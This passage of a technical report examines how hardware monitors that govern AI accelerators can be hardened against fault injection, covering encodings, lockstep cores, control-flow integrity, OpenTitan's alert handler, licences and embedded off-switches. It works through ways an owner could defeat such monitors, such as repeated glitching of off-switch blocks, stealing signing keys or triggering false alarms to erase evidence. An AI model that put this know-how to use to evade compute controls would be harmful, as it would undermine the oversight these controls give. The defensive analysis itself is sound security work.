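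Each sensor on OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip signals an alarm over two wires. A change on either wire counts as an alarm, which accepts more false alarms so that an attacker cannot silence a sensor by blocking one wire. All 11 alarms are enabled after a reset, but software can clear an alarm once it has been triggered because, according to OpenTitan, a false alarm early in start-up would otherwise persist until the next reset. Firmware can later make an alarm persist until reset, or disable it if it causes trouble, and then lock these settings. On a monitor of AI computation, the accelerator's owner should not be able to disable alarms.

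The owner may also want false alarms. The ISSCC guide warns that an attacker can deliberately trigger sensors to put a device out of service. An owner who wants to weaken the monitor could instead cause occasional alarms and blame them on the sensors until the inspectors agree to a looser threshold. Inspectors can resist this pressure if they have false-alarm rates from machines the owner does not control.

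## Hardening the monitor's logic against a fault that gets through

Some disturbances will get past the glitch detectors, so the monitor's logic also has to cope with wrong values. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* tell designers to assume at first that an attacker can force any node (any wire or register in the circuit) to any value, and to work out the worst that could follow. Designers then narrow the analysis to the faults that are easiest to cause, such as a group of bits going to all 0s or all 1s, or a badly timed reset.

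On a monitor, this exercise soon identifies a few wires that matter far more than the rest. If a single wire carries the "over the limit" result to the circuit that stops the accelerator, one fault on that wire in the right cycle defeats the whole device. Surviving any single fault may not be enough, because the best attacks can hit two nodes in quick succession. Designers might accept that risk in a monitor that only has to deter a cautious company, but they should not accept it in one that enforces a treaty against a state.

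### Encoding states and decisions

Suppose the monitor's controller has four states. Two bits are enough to number them, but then a single flipped bit turns "stop" into "permit". Longer codes prevent this:

| State | Two-bit code | Eight-bit code |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 00 | 00001111 |
| Checking | 01 | 00110011 |
| Stop | 10 | 01010101 |
| Permit | 11 | 01101001 |

Any two of the eight-bit codes differ in four places, so a fault that flips one, two or three bits always produces an invalid pattern, and the controller can then stop the accelerator. Earl Grey's power manager uses sparse codes for the same reason. Each eight-bit code here also contains exactly four 1s. A fault that only sets bits, or only clears them, changes that count, so the controller can catch it however many bits it affects. If a disturbance left a random pattern in the register, the pattern would match "permit" one time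 in 256, compared with one in four for the short code.

The encoding protects the stored state but not the signals that determine the next one. If the "over the limit" wire carries the wrong value, the controller moves from "checking" to "permit" through a valid transition. Yes-or-no signals therefore need several bits too. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* define a 4-bit "true" as 0110 and "false" as 1001, so to change one into the other an attacker has to flip all four bits, two from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0.

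The design must also assign a meaning to the other 14 patterns. A circuit that lets the accelerator run should accept only 0110 and treat everything else as a refusal. A circuit that reads an alarm signal should treat anything except the exact "no alarm" pattern as an alarm.

A multi-bit signal loses its protection against faults if the circuit reduces it to a single wire at any point. OpenSecura's *[rom_ctrl] Make the mux select into a MuBi4* records how OpenTitan's engineers removed such a weak point from the block that checks the start-up code. After the check, a switch gives the rest of the chip access to that code. The engineers built the switch's 4-bit signal into the state machine's encoding, so the same four bits run all the way to the switch.

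OpenTitan advises that a signal granting permission should pass through a lot of logic in one cycle, while a signal refusing it should come almost directly from a register. As the supply voltage falls, the long path misses its timing first. If the design treats a late result as "not permitted", a shallow dip automatically blocks permission. The refusal signal's short path still works in a much deeper dip, and if a glitch disturbs the signal, the register restores it at the next clock edge.

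Counters are also safer if they end on an irregular value instead of all 0s. For example, the monitor could wait a minute before restarting after an unexplained reset, as suggested earlier. If that wait ended when the counter reached all 0s, a fault that cleared the counter would end it at once.

Synthesis software, which turns a written design into gates, can undo these protections by removing whatever looks redundant. If a designer specifies two registers to hold a value and its complement, the software may replace them with one register that has two outputs, so that one fault changes both. The designer has to mark such parts so that the software does not remove them, and then confirm that they are still present in the finished circuit.

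### Error-detecting codes

The monitor's log and measurements are too large to encode this way, but a few extra bits can protect each word of memory. The simplest code is parity, one extra bit that makes the total number of 1s even. The word 10110010 has four 1s, so its parity bit is 0. A single flipped bit makes the total odd and reveals the fault, but a second flipped bit makes it even again and hides the fault.

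Stronger error-correcting codes (ECC) add more bits and can detect any two flipped bits. They can also repair a single flip, which suits ordinary servers but is a doubtful benefit here. If three bits flip, the decoder may treat the result as a different word with one flip and "correct" it to a wrong value. The OpenTitan project therefore prioritizes detection over correction, unless the memory is likely to wear out.

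These codes protect data while it is in storage or on a bus. If the processor adds two numbers wrongly, it stores the wrong sum with a valid code. An old word also passes the check because it was valid when the chip wrote it. In one RP2350 attack, the one-time programmable memory returned such a stale word. The codes don't stop forgery either, because anyone who can choose the data can work out the matching extra bits, so the log also needs a cryptographic signature or keyed checksum.

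### What a second check is worth

Making the monitor perform an important check twice is an obvious defence against a fault in the check itself. Its value depends on whether the two checks fail independently:

chance of defeating both = p × c,

where p is the chance that one attempt defeats the first check, and c is the chance that the second check fails too when the first has failed. If p is one in 1,000 and the checks are independent, c is also one in 1,000, and the attacker succeeds once in a million attempts. If a fault in the first check carries over into the second half the time, the figure is one in 2,000. With three seconds per attempt, as in the attack on AMD's chips, the average waits are:

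| c | Success rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 35 days |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 100 minutes |
| 1 (always fail together) | 1 in 1,000 | 50 minutes |

Adding a third check that also fails half the time when the others do would increase the time from 100 minutes to 200. Reducing c from 1/2 to 1/100 would instead increase it from 100 minutes to 3.5 days, so a designer gains much more by separating two checks than by adding a third.

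Two copies of an instruction placed side by side run within nanoseconds of each other, so one disturbance can easily span both. Cojocar, Papagiannopoulos and Timmers (2017), in *Instruction Duplication*, found that repeating instructions gives no strong protection in practice. Repetition also increases the information that leaks through side channels such as power consumption, which could help an attacker steal the monitor's signing key.

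A random delay between the checks makes the second one harder to hit. Suppose the delay ranges from 0 to 255 clock cycles, and a well-aimed glitch would defeat the second check half the time. A one-cycle glitch hits the right cycle once in 256 attempts, so c falls to one in 512 and the overall success rate to one in 512,000. A 64-cycle glitch covers the right cycle a quarter of the time, so the overall rate is one in 8,000. But longer disturbances are also more likely to crash or reset the chip, as Koffas and Vadnala found.

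The delay has to come from a random source that the attacker cannot predict or disturb. It matters most against an expert attacker. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which precisely timed clock glitches worked every time on a well-studied target. For such an attacker p is close to 1, so two glitches are enough to defeat two checks at fixed times. It also helps if the second check tests the same fact differently. For example, the first check can confirm that the measurement is below the limit, and the second that the limit exceeds the measurement.

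An attacker can recover a key even if the monitor computes each result twice and compares the two perfectly. OpenTitan warns about statistical ineffective fault analysis (SIFA), which uses the attempts that leave the output correct. Suppose a fault can clear a certain bit but not set it. If the chip still gives the right answer, the bit was probably 0 already, and repeating the attack with many inputs gradually reveals the key. Duplication does not prevent this, because the attacker learns from the absence of an alarm. Locking the monitor after a set number of alarms would help, because the attempts that do corrupt a result set off alarms.

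### Two processors in lockstep

Lockstep applies a second check to an entire processor. Two copies run the same program on the same inputs, and a comparator raises an alarm if their outputs differ. Ibex, the processor in Earl Grey, can work this way. According to Ibex's *Security Features*, the second copy, or shadow core, receives all its inputs after a delay, and the comparator delays the main core's outputs to match. Ibex does not duplicate the instruction cache's memory or the registers that hold a program's working values. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists an error-correcting code to protect those registers and a check for stray signals that would overwrite them.

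*A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment* (Kottke and Steininger, 2004) describes a design for cars in which the second core runs 1.5 clock cycles behind the first. By the time the comparator detects a mismatch, the first core may already have written a wrong value to memory, so the design holds each write back for two cycles, until the comparison has finished. Holding back a monitor's output in the same way would keep a wrong "permit" from reaching the accelerator before the alarm is raised.

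The alarm line is another target. Kottke and Steininger gave it two wires, which read 01 or 10 in normal operation and 00 or 11 after an error. The two normal values alternate with every check, so a wire stuck at one value soon shows up. In simulated tests with stuck wires, their design detected every fault. By contrast, CHIPS Alliance's *Dual-Core Lockstep (DCLS)* describes another open design that reports an error on a single wire and leaves the response to the chip's builder.

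*SYNFI* (2022) tested this weakness in OpenTitan's lockstep with a tool that analyses a circuit before manufacture. The tool first flipped a bit in the address of the main core's next instruction. The comparator detected the mismatch, which also showed that synthesis had not removed the second core's comparison logic. But one further fault could suppress the error flag, so an attacker would need two faults, which the best equipment can inject.

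A monitor that recomputes some of the accelerator's results doesn't need to duplicate all the circuitry that does this arithmetic. A fault that corrupts the recomputation will almost certainly make its result differ from the accelerator's, and a cheater needs the two to match. The lockstep pair only has to cover the comparison and the decisions that follow from it, which takes a much smaller circuit.

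### When both copies share a supply

Lockstep relies on the two cores not making the same mistake at the same time. A laser affects a small spot and usually hits only one core, but a supply disturbance reaches both cores and the comparator. Both cores have the same slowest path, which fails first when the voltage falls. If that path is handling the same data in each core, both may capture the same wrong value, and the comparator will detect no difference.

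Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Major safety standards predict very high rates of it when both cores share a chip. In *Analysis of common cause faults in dual core architectures*, Tummeltshammer (2009) asked whether those predictions were reasonable for cores that compare their outputs so quickly.

In *Power supply induced common cause faults*, Tummeltshammer and Steininger (2009) subjected three dual-core processors, two of them commercial chips, to short supply outages. A pair of cores with no additional protection was vulnerable. The most effective remedies were running the cores at slightly different times, and combining a voltage monitor with wider timing margins.

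*Replicated processors on a single die* (Steininger and Tummeltshammer, 2011) reports later simulations and experiments in which a common-cause failure occurred only when the fault struck both cores at almost exactly the same place and moment. Even small differences between the cores made such failures far less likely. A designer can easily create these differences by delaying one core, laying it out differently or giving it wider timing margins.

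These results are encouraging, but the researchers were concerned with accidents. A disturbance that gets past both cores once in 100,000 random outages is harmless in a car, but an attacker can search for the exact depth and timing that work and repeat them indefinitely.

*Safety != Security*, a 2017 study by Wiersma and Pareja, tested lockstep against deliberate attacks on two modern microcontrollers with the car industry's highest safety rating, ASIL-D. Chips with that rating rely mainly on lockstep processors, as InfoconDB's *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security* explains, and engineers commonly thought that lockstep would also stop fault injection. Wiersma and Pareja first measured how the chips responded to faults in a laboratory setup, then attacked their debugging interfaces under more realistic conditions.

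The safety mechanisms did not adequately protect the chips in either arrangement. The researchers took about a week to prepare an attack on each, and once they had found the best settings, they could repeat it in less than an hour. At one hour per machine, attacking 10,000 monitors would take one person about five years of work. That is a quarter of the earlier estimate for AMD's servers, although those had no safety rating.

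The study shows that a safety certificate does not guarantee resistance to attack. It is weaker evidence that two cores readily produce the same error, because the circuit that locks a debugging interface may lie outside the duplicated cores, where lockstep cannot protect it. For a monitor, either explanation is a reason to separate the two copies as far as possible and to give everything outside them its own protection.

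Separate supplies would address the cause more directly. A patent application by Meriac (2019), *Lockstep Processing Systems and Methods*, proposes temporarily disconnecting some of the cores from their normal power source and running them from a second one, so that a disturbance on the first source would affect only the cores still connected to it. A monitor could keep its two cores on separate supplies permanently by using two small regulators, but a disturbance of the regulators' common input might pass through both, and an electromagnetic pulse could still reach both cores.

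### Keeping the program on its path

A fault can also make a processor jump to the wrong place in its program. If a monitor's software measures a workload, compares it with a limit and then signs a report, a jump from the measurement straight to the signature would produce a validly signed report of a comparison that never took place.

Control-flow integrity (CFI) methods are designed to detect such jumps. Many give points in the program a signature and compare it with the expected value at intervals. This check often happens only at the end of a function, when the attacker's code may already have done its damage.

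*SCRAMBLE-CFI* (Nasahl and Mangard, 2023) proposes encrypting each function of a program with a slightly different key, using a circuit that OpenTitan already has for encrypting stored data. Each key combines the normal key with a 5-bit or 20-bit number assigned to the function. Before the processor calls a function, the program loads that function's number into a protected register. If a fault sends the processor to another function instead, the circuit decrypts the code with the wrong number and returns garbage, which the processor will very probably fail to decode, raising an alarm.

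The scheme increased hardware area by less than 3.97 per cent and running time on a standard set of small benchmark programs by 7.02 per cent. Lockstep more than doubles the processor's area.

| Diversion | Example on a monitor | Does SCRAMBLE-CFI stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| To a function that the current one cannot call | From measuring to signing | Yes |
| To the wrong side of a branch | Treating "over the limit" as "within it" | No |
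| To another point in the same function | Skipping the comparison | No |

The first row also has a small gap. When a program chooses at run time which function to call, all possible targets must share a number, so a fault can still swap one target for another. Such calls are rare, and a monitor's programmers could avoid them.

The second row matters most for a monitor because the monitor's final verdict often depends on a single branch. Nasahl and Mangard suggest that encrypting smaller blocks of code separately could extend the protection to critical parts. Without that protection, the branch needs multi-bit values, a repeated check or lockstep.

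OpenTitan also has partial defences with less overhead. The processor checks that each instruction address follows correctly from the last, but AMIQ EDA's *Security Features*, a copy of the Ibex manual, states that this check is off after branches and resets. An attacker would most want to change the address at those moments. Ibex can also insert dummy instructions at random intervals, which makes it harder to time a glitch. The compiler adds code that keeps a second copy of each return address, and it places an illegal instruction after certain jumps so that skipping the jump triggers an error.

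### CHERI under emulated faults

A monitor that reads data from an untrusted accelerator may also contain ordinary programming errors. One defence is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a processor design that replaces each pointer, or memory address, with a "capability". This holds the address, the range of memory the program may use, what it may do there, and a tag that marks the capability as genuine. The hardware checks these at every access, so a bug that would write beyond the end of an array causes an error instead.

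CHERI's designers excluded physical attacks from the threats it addresses. In a master's thesis, *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) examined how faults would affect CHERI. Schreyer modified a software emulator of a CHERI processor so that a program could flip a chosen bit in a capability, or carry out a write while skipping the check before it. The test programs contained the kinds of bug that CHERI normally makes harmless.

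| Attack | Bit flips needed | What they corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forged pointer | 1 | The tag |
| Writing past the end of an array | 1 | The memory range |
| Changing a variable that controls a decision | 1 | The memory range |
| Redirecting the program | 1 or 2 | The range, or the range and the tag |
| Using memory after the program has released it | 1 | The record of released memory |

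Redirecting the program with one flip also requires a suitable genuine capability for the attacker to copy. In some of these attacks, the attacker could skip a check instead of flipping bits, and in the attacker's best case one skip was enough. A more elaborate attack failed, partly because the attacker would have had to restore the tags of at least eight pointers. Without CHERI, exploiting the same bugs requires no faults, so CHERI still makes an attack harder. On a monitor, it would stop attackers who can only send bad data, but not those who can also inject faults.

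An emulator can show what a particular fault does, but not how hard the fault is to cause. Schreyer could pick the exact bit and instruction, while a supply glitch disturbs many circuits at once and may crash the processor. The fault counts are therefore minimums, and the emulation provides no success rates for the redundancy calculation. The emulator also did not model error-correcting memory, which could repair or detect many of the bit flips.

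The test that skips the check is more relevant to clock and voltage attacks. But CHERI performs the check and the write in one instruction, so a real glitch might disrupt both or neither. Whether a glitch can remove the check alone depends on the chip's circuit, so Schreyer proposes repeating the tests on real CHERI hardware. Until then, a monitor's designer should assume that a glitch can remove the check alone, and add a separate address check before each critical write.

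### Fixed-function or programmable?

Many of these defences exist because a processor runs software. Nasahl and Mangard list places to attack a processor, including its registers, instruction cache, buses and memory, and the stages that fetch, decode and execute instructions. A fixed-function monitor, built from state machines, counters and comparators, has no instructions to skip or program to redirect. It is also small enough that a designer could examine every state and duplicate the whole circuit.

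A fixed-function monitor also loads no firmware. The attacks on the Tegra X2 and AMD's Secure Processor both made the chip run the attackers' code at start-up, which is impossible on a device that runs no code. The monitor still has to read its settings and keys from permanent memory, however, and a fault can corrupt that reading, as happened on the RP2350.

However, nobody can repair or adapt a fixed-function monitor once it is made. As with the RP2350, a correction would need new silicon and would do nothing for the devices already sold. Replacing a generation of accelerators would take years, and AI methods could change a lot in that time. The monitor could accept a new numerical limit in a signed message, but not new logic for recognising a new kind of workload. Any loophole its owner found would stay open until the hardware was replaced.

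It is probably better to divide the work between a programmable part and a small fixed-function part. The programmable part would interpret the workload, because those rules are the most likely to change. The fixed part would keep the time and the log, verify signatures on updates, and let the accelerator run only while it keeps receiving a fresh, multi-bit "permit". A fault in the programmable part could still misclassify a workload, and the fixed part could not detect this. But the fault could not extend a licence, erase the log or install new firmware, so the attacker would have to repeat it for each misclassification.

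## Turning an alarm, or the monitor's silence, into a stopped accelerator

A glitch detector or a mismatch between two lockstep cores only produces an alarm signal. That signal has to reach a circuit that can stop the accelerator. An attacker may block the signal or disable the monitor before it sends one.

### An alarm's path through OpenTitan's alert handler

On Earl Grey, alarms go to a hardware block called the alert handler, which has 64 alert lines in the version OpenTitan documents. Each line uses a pair of wires that carry opposite values, 01 in normal operation and 10 during an alert. If both wires carry the same value, the handler treats the line as damaged and raises its own alert.

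A wire stuck at its normal value causes no mismatch until the line changes, which might not happen for years. The handler therefore tests the lines with signals called pings, which the sender must answer by switching its wires to 10 and back. A timer picks the alert line at random and waits a random time between pings, so an attacker can't predict the next test.

OpenTitan describes the pings as coming every few microseconds, but its specified timer waits up to 65,535 clock cycles, or about 1.4 milliseconds on average at 24 MHz. Only every second ping goes to an alert line, and the lines share these pings, so a particular line gets one about every 175 milliseconds. Pings will expose a line that someone has permanently disabled, but probably not one blocked for a few microseconds during a glitch.

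Firmware assigns each alert to one of four classes. An alert normally interrupts the processor so that software can deal with the cause and clear the interrupt. Two counters cover the case where the processor has crashed or an attacker controls it. One counts the alerts in a class and starts escalation when the count passes a threshold. The other, off by default, starts escalation if software leaves the interrupt uncleared for too long.

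Escalation has up to four phases. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module* lists the action for each phase on the project's first silicon. The starting times below apply the example settings in the alert handler's documentation to a 24 MHz clock:

| Phase | Action | Starts after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send the processor an interrupt that software cannot mask | 0 |
| 1 | Erase secrets | 42 µs |
| 2 | Disable most functions until the next power cycle ("virtual scrap") | 0.46 ms |
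| 3 | Reset the chip | 4.6 ms |

A 2 GHz accelerator runs about 9 million cycles in 4.6 milliseconds. That hardly matters in a training run that lasts weeks, but even 42 microseconds is a long time to leave a signing key exposed. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* describes a faster setting for critical alerts, which takes the chosen action on the first alert. The signal then needs four clock cycles to arrive, or at least six to eight if the sender uses a different clock of the same frequency, and eight cycles last a third of a microsecond.

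The handler must also be working to respond. Each escalation line ends in a receiver that takes its action if the handler's regular pings stop. The longest normal gap between pings on one line is about 22 milliseconds plus the time for replies, so the receiver has to wait longer than that before acting. But the receivers, like the power manager's 128-cycle timeout, stop counting if their clock source stops. For attacks on the secure clock, OpenTitan recommends a separate network that would carry the alarm straight to the most severe response without needing any clock.

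Two features of Earl Grey's alert handler would be dangerous on a monitor. First, the handler ignores every alert until firmware enables it. The chip's sensor alarms are on from reset, but the handler cannot respond to them during early start-up, when most of the published attacks on other chips took place. A monitor should have a fixed hardware response that works before any firmware runs. Second, a reset clears the alert counters. If escalation begins at the 16th alert, an attacker could stop after 15, reset the chip and start again, so a monitor should keep its count in memory that survives a reset.

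### Why sleeping blocks get no pings

A block whose clock has stopped cannot reply to a ping, and the handler would treat its silence as an attack. Earl Grey's designers therefore divided the alert lines into 24 low-power groups. The clock and reset managers signal to the handler which groups are stopped. For those groups, the handler's receivers acknowledge the pings themselves and ignore any alerts. OpenTitan's *alert handler testplan* includes a test that stopped senders can leave pings unanswered without causing a timeout error. When a group wakes, the handler restarts that group's lines and resumes the pings, which expose any line that fails to recover.

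Software can stop some of these groups. According to OpenTitan, software can directly stop the clocks of peripherals, such as serial ports. For cryptographic blocks, it can only send a hint, and the clock stops once the block has been idle for 10 cycles. It cannot control the clocks of the alert handler, the sensors or the timers while the chip is awake, but putting the chip to sleep stops the alert handler too.

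Compromised software can therefore silence the alarms of an idle cryptographic block. The harm is limited because a stopped block computes nothing that a glitch could corrupt. But an alert raised just before the clock stops can get stuck in the sender, and the block's registers may still hold a key.

The risk would be much greater if software could stop the group containing the circuit that sends the monitor's stop signal, because an attacker could then block the signal without triggering any alarm. That circuit should be with the sensors, in the group that software cannot control. A fault could also make a running group look stopped, so the clock and reset managers send multi-bit status signals.

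### Making the accelerator depend on a live monitor

A monitor that has lost power cannot send a stop signal, so the accelerator must fail closed, meaning it stops when the monitor fails or goes silent. The designer has to make the accelerator depend on something that only a working monitor supplies. Remote control raises a similar problem. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block any "stop" message, so they consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch.

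| What the accelerator needs | When it stops if the monitor dies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regular "all OK" signal | After one or a few missed signals | The owner can copy a simple signal |
| A key for each session | At the start of the next session | The accelerator may still hold the current key |
| An unexpired licence | When the licence runs out, if another circuit enforces it | The remaining time may be months |
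| Data that passes through the monitor | When it has used the data already loaded | The monitor must keep up with a fast link |

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any accelerator that misses one. A missed signal would reveal a problem but would not stop the accelerator. To stop it, the monitor could send the signal to a gate, a small circuit on the accelerator's die that blocks its work when the signal is missing.

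The gate should run on the accelerator's own supply and clock. It then has power whenever the accelerator does, and an attacker who slows its clock slows the accelerator equally. To prevent the owner from replaying old signals, the gate could send the monitor a single-use random number (a nonce) and accept only a reply computed from it with a secret key. If each reply let the accelerator run for 2 million clock cycles, a 2 GHz accelerator would stop within a millisecond of the monitor's failure. But the gate also shares the accelerator's noisy supply, so it needs wide timing margins and multi-bit values.

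A session key works best at start-up. Petrie and Aarne describe deriving one from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret number. If the PUF measures the mesh in the enclosure wall, breaking the mesh destroys the key, even without a battery. An accelerator whose firmware is encrypted with that key can't start again. But generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack in progress. A thief who gets the unencrypted firmware once can also start every accelerator, and one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

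Keys for network traffic work better here. In one flexHEG protocol, the monitor creates a new key for its accelerator's outgoing data and shares it only with the monitors of approved accelerators. If only the monitors hold these keys, an accelerator whose monitor has stopped working cannot exchange readable data with the other accelerators in a large job.

A licence can limit time or computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a quota of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows severely until its user gets a new licence. The new licence can arrive online or on physical media. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner could save up a quota counted in clock cycles by secretly leaving the chip idle. A time limit avoids this but depends on a trustworthy real-time clock. Neither limit protects against a failed monitor if no other circuit checks the licence.

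A monitor on the data path needs no separate stop signal. An attacker could try to rewire the link around it, so the data should be encrypted with keys that only monitors hold. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's link to the wider network would take work equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for the fast links between accelerators and 11 per cent for the memory connection. Dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently. A monitor closer to the accelerator's core is harder to bypass but has more data to handle.

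Together, these methods cover more failures than any one of them alone. The gate stops an accelerator that still has data to work on, encrypted links prevent it from joining a large job without its monitor, and a licence lets an outside authority withdraw permission.

### Off-switches embedded throughout the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes replacing the single gate with thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the accelerator. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, and refuses to perform it without permission. The blocks work independently:

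1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its essential operation does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce and sends it to an outside authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
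5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working again.

The nonce makes each licence unique. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10^-25. The block stores only a public key, so an attacker who reads its contents learns nothing that helps forge a licence. By contrast, attackers can use the keys taken from AMD's Secure Processor to forge reports elsewhere.

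Most of a block's area goes to checking signatures, which takes about 9,000 gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

The operational drawbacks may matter more. Every power cycle sets the allowances to zero, so the owner needs new licences before the accelerator can work again. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection. Petrie also puts the outgoing nonces at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits take up 160 kilobytes, so the estimate fits a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. Owners of isolated data centres may worry that someone could hide stolen data in the outgoing nonces.

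How would the design withstand glitching? Petrie argues that glitches against a single circuit are usually unreliable, and that an attacker would have to succeed against thousands of separate ones. However, the attacker does not have to defeat them all at once. A block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance until it does some work or loses power. The attacker could therefore leave the accelerator idle and repeat the glitch until every block had accepted one. If each attempt defeats each of N blocks independently with probability p, then

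average number of attempts ≈ (ln N + 0.58) ÷ p.

With p at one in 1,000 and three seconds per attempt, as in the earlier examples, a single block takes 50 minutes. Ten thousand blocks take about 9,800 attempts, or just over eight hours, which is only about ten times as long.

Another of Petrie's countermeasures would close this gap by giving each block a glitch detector that resets the block's allowance to zero. Any attempt that trips the detectors then wipes out earlier successes, and the attacker must again defeat nearly all the blocks at once. The redundancy therefore depends on how reliably the detectors catch glitches. Petrie also recommends that the blocks check their licences at random times, because a single supply dip could otherwise disturb thousands of identical checks in the same cycle.

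An attacker could also target the allowance. A fault that clears it does no harm, since the block stops at zero, but one that sets its highest bits could grant years of use. Petrie suggests redundant counters where possible. The designer should also cap how much one licence can add, so that a false licence cannot fill the counter. An attacker who could make a block repeat an old nonce could reuse an old licence, so the random numbers behind the nonces should combine several sources.

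Petrie would mix in other types of block so that one flaw does not defeat the whole chip. One type uses a permanent counter in place of random numbers, but an attacker might disable the high voltage needed to write to it. Another uses no cryptography but stores 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and each licence must reveal the 50 bits that the block selects. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an attacker might know half the bits and need about 2^25 guesses to find the unknown bits for a new licence, or about a year at one guess a second.

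The blocks check only whether the accelerator has permission to run, not what it is computing. An on-site monitor could grant that permission itself by signing short-lived licences as long as the workload passed its checks. But Petrie's main design builds the public key into the chip's wiring, so every chip made from the same pattern has the same key. An attacker who stole one monitor's signing key could unlock them all. To tie each accelerator to its own monitor, the manufacturer would have to store a different public key in each chip's fuses.

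Ansari rates embedded off-switches as still needing research and development, the same grade as on-chip metering. Unlike a single enclosed monitor, they have no single point of failure, but they are exposed across the chip's whole surface. The two could complement each other, with the enclosed monitor assessing the workload and the off-switches enforcing the result.

### Matching the response to the alarm

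Stopping the accelerator is one possible response to an alarm. The right response depends on how easily someone can reverse it and on whether the attacker is covert or overt.

| Response | How to reverse it | Best use | Harm from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Not needed | Tamper evidence against a covert attacker | An inspector's time |
| Pause the accelerator | Send the next permit | A first or isolated alarm | A short delay |
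| Reset the monitor and accelerator | Restart from a saved copy | Possible corruption of the monitor | Work since the last saved copy |
| Erase keys | Install and register new keys | Possible key theft | The machine is out of use until someone visits |
| Destroy the accelerator | Replace it | Tamper response against an overt attacker | Tens of thousands of dollars |

The record of an alert must survive the response to it. Earl Grey's alert handler can freeze a snapshot of its state at the first serious alert, before side effects set off others, and OpenTitan recommends storing this snapshot in an always-on part of the chip. A monitor should also copy it to permanent memory, because the owner can unplug the machine. Unplugging it would also end the "virtual scrap" state, which OpenTitan specifies as lasting only until the next power cycle.

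Large AI jobs already cope with interruptions. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. A monitor that only paused the job would have added about 24 interruptions at a rate of one false alarm per device per century.

An accelerator could slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari cites a proposal in which a GPU without a valid licence falls back to 1 per cent of its performance. A fleet of 10,000 unlicensed GPUs would have the capacity of 100 licensed ones, enough for maintenance or a small service. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a security flaw found in a fallback mode that nobody can revoke would be impossible to fix without the owner's cooperation.

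There are three proposed ways to destroy an accelerator. Large capacitors could apply excessive voltage to critical parts of the chip, which requires no change to the die and so could suit existing accelerators. Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could be spread through the chip, but the manufacturer has to design them in. The third and most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn on the chip's surface. Each mechanism has to finish before the attacker gets past the monitor and before its own power runs out.

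A monitor that only has to prove past use can rely on tamper evidence and needs none of these. Even when a monitor enforces promises about future use, a voltage alarm alone should never destroy an accelerator. A lightning strike or a saboteur with access to the building's power supply could trigger the detectors in every machine at once, and replacing 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $300 million. Breaking into an enclosure takes work on each machine, so a broken mesh is better grounds for destruction, especially if two different sensors confirm it. A single voltage alarm should trigger a pause or a reset, and repeated alarms should trigger key erasure.

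The owner may also want to trigger the response. A company that had used a few accelerators for forbidden work could set off their alarms before an inspection, destroying the evidence along with the keys. If each accelerator in a fleet of 10,000 averaged one false alarm per century, inspectors would expect about 100 false alarms a year, give or take 10, so ten deliberate alarms would not stand out. The monitor should therefore erase its signing key but keep its signed log, and inspectors should examine every machine that has erased its keys. An owner who rents out accelerators could also use alarms to interrupt a customer's work.

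Outsiders who control the licences can cause much wider damage. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states will not accept that someone else can switch off their computers. One answer is for a group of governments to share control of the licences. If every member has to approve a licence, any one of them can stop the accelerators. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring only one approval for some licences, which prevents any single government from imposing a shutdown but lets any of them undermine one.

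Petrie and Aarne suggest using three monitors from different manufacturers inside the machine and following the majority. One compromised monitor could then neither stop the accelerator nor let it run by itself. If the accelerator needed permission from all three, a single compromised monitor could stop it.

### Keeping the accelerator blocked at wake-up

After any reset, deep sleep or loss of power, the accelerator should remain blocked until the monitor has shown that it works. A suitable sequence is:

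1. The gate on the accelerator starts closed, with an allowance of zero.
2. Once its supply and clock are steady, the monitor adds one to a permanent count of attempted starts. It then checks its firmware.
3. It enables and locks its alarms, restarts its clock checks and pings every alert line.
4. It reads the record of earlier alarms and the cause of the restart. Unless it still has the log for the work in the accelerator's memory, it clears that memory.
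5. The gate sends a new nonce, the monitor returns a valid reply, and the accelerator starts.

The count in step 2 has to come before the check, or an attacker could cut the power after a failed attempt and leave no trace. OpenTitan also increases a permanent counter before it checks the secret tokens that move a chip between its factory, production and repair states, and it allows no further state changes after 24 attempts. A monitor restarts far more often than a chip changes state, so it should also record each success and limit only the failures.

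Step 3 must not depend on settings from before the sleep. OpenTitan's *Clock Manager HWIP Technical Specification* describes a planned change that would save power by letting the clock manager lose its settings in deep sleep. Software would have to restore these settings, which control the frequency checks, after each wake-up. If an attacker blocked the restoration on a monitor, the checks would stay off, so the hardware should refuse to continue until they are running. The pings should go through the lines in order. With Earl Grey's random timer, it would take about 0.8 seconds on average to reach all 64 lines.

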